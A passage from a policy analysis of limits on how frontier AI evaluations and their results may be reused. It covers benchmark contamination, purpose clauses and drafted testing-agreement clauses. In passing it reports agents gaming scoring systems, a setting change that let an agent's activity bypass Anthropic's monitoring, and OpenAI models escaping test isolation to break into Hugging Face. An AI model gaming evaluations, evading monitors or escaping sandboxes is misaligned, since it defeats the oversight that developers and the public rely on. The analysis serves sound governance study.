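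The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. This claim is harder for outsiders to check, but Anthropic says flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12, a model that splits it into 10 tokens averages a loss of 1.2 per token, and one that splits it into 15 averages 0.8. Averaging over characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a shared test text.

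Larsen and colleagues still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think it would slow progress somewhat and that developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't reflect later training, and Kaplan would keep tracking it alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone. But even a limit based partly on perplexity would give developers a reason to distort a measurement that their own researchers rely on.

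### How well the technical limits work

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct protection against leaked answers. About 85% of METR's tasks were private in March 2026. When METR excluded the public ones, the 50% time horizon changed by only 5% to 10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model was simply good at a handful of them. It is difficult to tell a leak from a real strength when a test has few tasks.

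Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, which is a drawback of the US government's classified cyber benchmark. It doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scoring system either, because the agent can do that without knowing the task in advance.

Some benchmark designers put a unique marker string in every test file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the tasks keep it. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, had such a string, but OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report disclosed that parts of the benchmark still ended up in the training data. A marker can at least help reveal a leak, because a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on a file containing it.

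Replacing old tasks with new ones limits the damage from leaks and keeps a test difficult enough to be useful. METR did this in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. It also added tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation, and METR's staff did not find any of the models' designs useful. Judgement tasks are harder to turn into training exercises because a computer cannot easily mark them. But new tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to attempt them. Scores on old and new tasks are also comparable only if testers run some of the same models on both.

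Reviewing what agents did during a test is probably the best defence against gaming the scoring system. Hamin and Edelman recommend searching the records with AI tools, closing loopholes and telling agents clearly what they may not do. METR flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, then has several people check them. This is partly why a full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, a long time for companies that want to quote a score on the day they release a model.

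Evaluators can state limits on interpretation with very little effort, but those limits work only if readers see them. METR published its note on common misreadings in January 2026, and three months later The Star was still describing people who used the chart for claims it could not support. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It could have withheld those figures, but it publishes its data and code, so someone else could have calculated them and left out the warning.

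## Which limits held, and how they would work for frontier model tests

The earlier cases suggest four explanations for why some limits last, though none fits every case. Someone set the limit before the first request, named the forbidden use, withheld the data or access altogether, or left the decision to people who would not benefit from the new use.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "broad wording" means that officials relied on a general power or a loosely worded rule. "Informal practice" means that people changed the use without changing any rule.

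| Case | Thing repurposed | Route of drift | Limit in place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers' fingerprints | New laws and links to other databases | Purpose clause and search conditions | One purpose became ten |
| Section 702 | Messages of foreign targets | Broad wording and informal practice | Sunset clause; ban on most crime-only searches since 2024 | Far fewer known searches on Americans, but some went unlogged |
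| German lorry toll | Lorries' routes | Broad wording | Purpose clause, then a named ban | Ban has stood since 2004 |
| COVIDSafe | Records of who had been near whom | None known | Named ban from launch | No known police use |
| TraceTogether | Records of who had been near whom | Broad wording | Ministers' promise, then a law with seven exceptions | One police request, which produced nothing useful |
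| SafeWA | Venue check-ins | Broad wording | Premier's promise, then a named ban | Police got data on 2,400 people before the ban |
| Luca | Venue check-ins | Informal practice | Purpose limit in law, and encryption | Police got 21 people's details without a legal basis |
| Corona-Warn-App | Nothing | None | No central record of contacts | Police had nothing to obtain |
| UNSCOM | Inspectors' access to Iraq | Informal practice | UN mandate | American agencies used the access for espionage |
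| NASA's aviation reports | Pilots' accounts of their mistakes | None known | Use bar, and NASA returns the names | Use bar still stands |
| Comair | An airline's safety reports | Broad wording | Disclosure rule for the government's copy only | Crash victims' lawyers got the reports |
| Cyber threat sharing | Companies' reports of attacks | Broad wording | Purpose clause, use bar and sunset clause | Protections lapsed twice |
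| US model testing | Tests, results and staff | New orders and informal practice | Voluntary agreements with unpublished terms | Results also inform competition with China |
| Export controls on Anthropic | A safeguard test and a power over exports | Crisis and broad wording | Legal definition of an export | Anthropic switched off two models for 18 days or more |
| Supply-chain designation | A power against saboteurs | Broad wording | Definitions in two laws | Two courts disagreed |
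| EU AI Act | Evaluation findings | None yet | Stated purpose and confidentiality | Untested |
| Benchmarks and compute thresholds | Published measurements | Informal practice and new laws | Warnings and secret tasks | Wide reuse in sales, forecasts and law |

### Testing the four explanations

Limits set before the first request should last longer, because nobody yet depends on the new use. COVIDSafe and SafeWA fit this pattern well. The German toll ban fits it worst, because parliament passed it after a court had already ordered a seizure, yet it has lasted 22 years. Eurodac's original purpose clause predated any request but lasted less than 13 years before lawmakers widened it. The German request came conveniently early, before the toll had started, and showed lawmakers which gap to close. Before any model arrives, a model evaluator could get the same warning by asking government lawyers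 to draft a demand for its results.

Bans on named uses have mostly held up better than lists of purposes. The toll ban and the aviation rule still stand, while Eurodac's list of purposes and the US testing centre's mission both grew. But Eurodac also banned passing data to countries outside the system, and lawmakers made an exception for deportations. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department fits the pattern least, because it precisely named two forbidden uses and the department still demanded the removal of both bans. The toll ban binds the police by law, whereas Anthropic relied on a contract with the customer that wanted those uses.

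The Corona-Warn-App is the clearest example of data that nobody could misuse because nobody had collected it. UNSCOM fits this explanation worst. Iraq never gave the inspectors its military communications, but their access to the country let American technicians install antennas and intercept them. Withholding one thing gives little protection if someone can use the remaining access to get it. For example, a tester who never receives a model's weights may still copy some of its abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Officials can also find another source, as with the June export order, which began with research at Amazon that no government testing agreement covered.

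Several limits failed where the body that wanted the new use also decided whether to allow it. For example, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic also wrote the risk assessment against the company. The FBI fits this explanation least well, because its own staff still approve searches for information on Americans, yet the number of known searches fell sharply after 2022. Reviews by Justice Department lawyers and the threat of losing the law that allows the searches probably helped. Having a separate body decide does not guarantee that a limit will hold either, since nobody refused the police in the Luca case.

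Seventeen hand-picked cases cannot show how often any kind of limit works. The four explanations came from these same cases, so the cases are a weak test of them. The cases are also not independent, since five are Covid apps from 2020 and 2021 and three involve the current US administration's dealings with AI companies. They do show that none of the explanations is a reliable rule, because each has at least one clear exception. They can also show how a limit works. For example, an operator cannot hand over a record that does not exist, and it does not take a large sample to establish that.

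### Differences between a model and a personal record

Unlike an asylum seeker, a developer can bargain, so a testing agreement can allow some secondary uses if the developer freely consents. Anthropic's June commitments are a doubtful example of free consent because the company made them under export controls.

Developers can repurpose tests too. A company whose model passes a narrow test on nerve agents might advertise it as "government tested". Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a rule that would prevent this. A finding would apply only within a stated boundary, which would specify the version tested, its permitted uses and anything the testers left out. Nobody could apply the finding to the developer or the brand in general.

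A toll record describes a past event, but a test result may concern something that will happen unless somebody acts, such as the release on Friday of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Withholding that result would defeat the purpose of the test.

Unlike a record, a model can also do work. Suppose a model needs an hour to search a software package for security flaws. An agency running 100 copies day and night for 30 days could search 72,000 packages, then delete the model on time and keep the list of flaws.

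Officials may not regard it as misuse to use a model for other purposes while testing it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote a colleague who expects the government to use models for defence during the 30-day test period as well as evaluating them. A list of software flaws found this way could help hospitals and power companies, but it would also help an intelligence agency break into foreign networks. A testing agreement therefore has to cover the model's output as well as who may use the model.

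### A 30-day test

Suppose a developer gives a public evaluator access from 1 to 30 June to a new model with its refusals switched off. The evaluator, which has no power to license models or fine anyone, wants to know whether the model could help someone attack a hospital network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists such "helpful-only" models, along with source code and training data, as resources an outside tester may need for high-stakes questions.

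Published proposals contain many of the terms a frontier model test would need. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before they start that states the question, the model version, the methods, the evidence they need and how long they need access. An oversight body would check that the access is proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with the developer.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests terms for evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. These include company-managed devices, time-limited sessions, restrictions on taking copies away, and logs that could reveal "scope creep", meaning evaluators looking beyond the agreed review. The paper also proposes legal protection for evaluators who stay within the agreed scope, which gives them a reason to do so.

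Very tight terms would make the test worse. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that outside evaluators already had trouble getting access and that growing security requirements would add to the difficulty. Flexibility can also be useful. In March 2026 an evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents, and METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. Testers should be able to follow up on an unexpected finding like this without waiting for a new agreement. Kalkar and colleagues would allow changes to the plan if the evaluator records and justifies them.

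Someone also has to keep the log of what testers do. If the developer keeps it, its staff could read the secret test questions and train the next model on them. If the evaluator keeps it, nobody outside can easily check the evaluator. A third organisation could store the log and open it only for an auditor. This could be one of the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors, or a state-approved verifier. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for that status but does not require developers to use an approved verifier.

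Finally, the terms need to be backed by a law. A contract binds only the developer and the evaluator, so an agency with its own power to demand records could ignore it. The law would have to expressly override those powers, as the COVIDSafe law did.

### Five requests for something else

During and after the test, five organisations ask to use it for their own purposes:

- An export office wants the result so that it can decide whether to restrict foreign users.
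- An intelligence agency wants to use the model to break into a foreign ministry's network.
- A consumer regulator wants the report as evidence that the developer exaggerated its safeguards.
- A procurement office wants the score so that it can choose between suppliers.
- A rival developer wants the results and the prompts that worked.

| Request | Purpose clause | Use bar | Access rule | Technical limit | Sunset clause | Audit |
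|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export office | Rules it out, unless the stated purpose is as broad as "national security" | Forbids trade restrictions based on the result, except in an emergency | Only the evaluator's director may release the result | Little effect, because a score fits in one phone call | The result expires when the developer changes the model | Compares the reasons for export orders with the list of who saw the result |
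| Intelligence agency | Rules it out, unless officials can call the operation a test | Forbids use against any outside system | Excludes staff of agencies that run cyber operations | Test machines have no internet connection | Accounts close on 30 June | Checks the prompts and what happened to any code |
| Consumer regulator | Rules it out | Keeps both copies of the report out of the case | The evaluator must tell the developer about any demand | Little effect | Protection continues for reports already written | Checks whether the case began with the report |
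| Procurement office | Allows it only with the developer's consent | Forbids officials to demand consent from bidders | The office sees a summary after release | Little effect | The result expires when the developer changes the model | Checks that buyers saw the test's limits |
| Rival developer | Rules it out | Forbids commercial use | No access, and testers must wait before joining a rival | A cap on answers makes the model harder to copy | Accounts close, but the duty of secrecy continues | Looks for unusually large numbers of answers |

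The clause for the export office has to cover indirect use. Otherwise officials could read the result, repeat the part of the test that worked and present the weakness as their own discovery. A testing agreement could close this gap in the same way as the aviation rule:

> No agency may use the test result, or anything it learned from the result, to restrict the model or penalise the developer, except under the emergency procedure.

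The export office could still run its own test on the released model, as long as it did not start from the evaluator's findings.

For the intelligence agency, the technical limit matters most, because an auditor may not read the log until after an attack. The evaluator should also install its own equipment, as UNMOVIC did in Iraq. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a legitimate test may uncover real flaws. The clause therefore has to deal with those flaws too:

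> Testers may use the model only to answer the questions in the test plan. Nobody may use the model, or anything it produces, against a system outside the test. The evaluator must report any flaw it finds in real software to the maker within seven days.

The deadline makes the flaws less valuable to spies. Excluding the agency's staff keeps out some of the government's best hackers, but they could help design the tasks without getting access to the model.

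The consumer regulator has the best claim of the five. If the developer misled its customers, the regulator should be able to prove it. The clause should therefore protect the report without protecting the underlying facts, and it should cover the developer's copy, which was the gap in the Comair case:

> No regulator may use either copy of the report as evidence against the developer. This protection does not cover other records or facts. A developer that quotes the report to promote its model loses the protection.

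The last sentence stops a company from advertising the favourable pages while keeping the rest out of court. If a regulator demands the report anyway, the evaluator could, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, tell the developer if the law allows it and ask a court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

The clause leaves open whether injured customers could use the report in a lawsuit. They may need it more than a regulator does, because they cannot order tests of their own. A qualified privilege, like the one a Florida court recognised for pilots' reports, would let a judge weigh the customers' need for the report against the harm its disclosure could do to future testing.

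The procurement office's request is mostly harmless, but the score could mislead it. The evaluator tested the model with refusals switched off, and the office would buy it with refusals switched on. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that in tests for procurement, each party should receive only the findings relevant to its own system. A clause might read:

After release, a purchasing office may see a summary of the result if the developer agrees. The summary must state which version the evaluator tested and with which safeguards. No office may require a bidder to agree.

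A rival developer should normally get nothing. But if the same attack works on the rival's model, keeping quiet would leave the rival's users exposed:

The evaluator may not give one developer's results to another. If a weakness found in one model could affect others, the evaluator must warn their developers without identifying the first developer or revealing its trade secrets.

Charnock and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before evaluators join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors, though they acknowledge this could make recruitment harder.

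All these clauses should bind anyone who receives information from the evaluator, including foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists sharing models with foreign governments among the matters that the American framework's secrecy leaves unclear.

### An emergency exception

Suppose the testers find on day 12 that the model can shut down a hospital's systems. They check the version due for release the following week, and a simple prompt gets past its safeguards. The testers would normally take these findings to the developer's senior safety official and then its board, two steps that Charnock and colleagues describe. No order is needed if the developer postpones the release, but if it refuses, officials need a lawful way to act on the result.

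Congress already has a draft of such a power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A licensed verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets out these steps:

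- The secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
- A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
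- Congress receives every order within three days.

The bill would be a clear improvement on the private letter to Anthropic because it sets a threshold for when a model is too dangerous and requires reasons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that Commerce had used export law for something it was not designed for, without an agreed threshold.

But the secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the secretary, would judge the secretary's own order. Until a final order was issued, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge ever deciding whether it was justified.

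The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited a lesser danger, such as use by a foreign army, might still be able to rely on export law.

An emergency exception for the testing agreement could keep the bill's structure and change several parts:

- Trigger: the evaluator finds in writing that a version in use or about to be released could help cause harm on the bill's scale, and that it adds substantially to what people can do with existing models.
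- Decision-maker: the evaluator refers the finding but does not decide. The commerce secretary and the head of a second department, which neither buys nor uses the model, must both sign the order.
- Record: the order states the evidence, the milder measures that officials considered, and who has seen the test result. The developer receives it the same day and Congress within three days.
- Time limit: the order ends after 21 days unless a judge extends it.
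- Later review: within 90 days, the Government Accountability Office publishes an unclassified report on whether the danger was real and whether anyone used the result for another purpose.

The comparison with existing models responds to Anthropic's complaint that several weaker models could do what officials feared Fable 5 would do. But if two developers had equally dangerous models, each could cite the other's model to argue against restrictions on its own. If existing models are just as dangerous, officials should consider restricting all of them.

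Twenty-one days would have been enough in June. But one case is weak evidence for setting a deadline, and some problems will take longer to fix, so a judge can extend the order.

The later review fills a gap that Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, found in Executive Order 14409, which requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict models, but calls for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction.

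The exception would lift the ban on use only to stop the danger, so the consumer regulator could not base a fine on the emergency finding.

### When limits could delay action on a real danger

An emergency procedure suits sudden dangers better than slow ones. Suppose the June test had instead suggested, with about 60% confidence, that the model could help a skilled team develop a pathogen over the next year. The exception would not apply because the danger is not imminent, but a health ministry would still want to know so that it could buy protective equipment or vaccines. An evaluator that read its purpose clause narrowly would not tell the ministry. Even in an emergency, staff might keep quiet if they feared punishment for an unlawful disclosure.

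Lawmakers can avoid much of this by setting stricter limits on what officials may do with a result than on who may know about it. The health ministry could use the warning to protect people, but an export office still could not use it against the developer. Officials who write safety rules could study anonymous summaries of many tests, which Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing with policymakers. The law should also protect staff who share a warning in good faith.

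Officials might reasonably want to restrict the pathogen model before the danger became imminent, but they would still need independent evidence or a new law to do so, which could take months. Sharing warnings more widely also makes leaks more likely.

The case for accepting the delay depends partly on whether developers can refuse to take part. If testing is voluntary, a developer that fears trade restrictions can withhold its model, leaving officials with no finding to act on. The EU can order an evaluation, so it risks less by using the results to enforce the law.

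American testing may be less voluntary than its official description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the programme under Executive Order 14409 became a system of required approval within weeks. If so, the case for strict limits depends less on the risk of driving developers away and more on the risk of political abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that a later administration will use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials secretly letting one party's national committee use a new model early, before an election, while denying the other party's committee the same access.

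For a voluntary programme, a bar on using results against the developer is probably worth the delay, provided the emergency exception works. A compulsory programme can reasonably let safety regulators use its results to enforce the law. Even then, there is little reason to let an intelligence agency use the test copy for its own operations, since that would not make the model safer.
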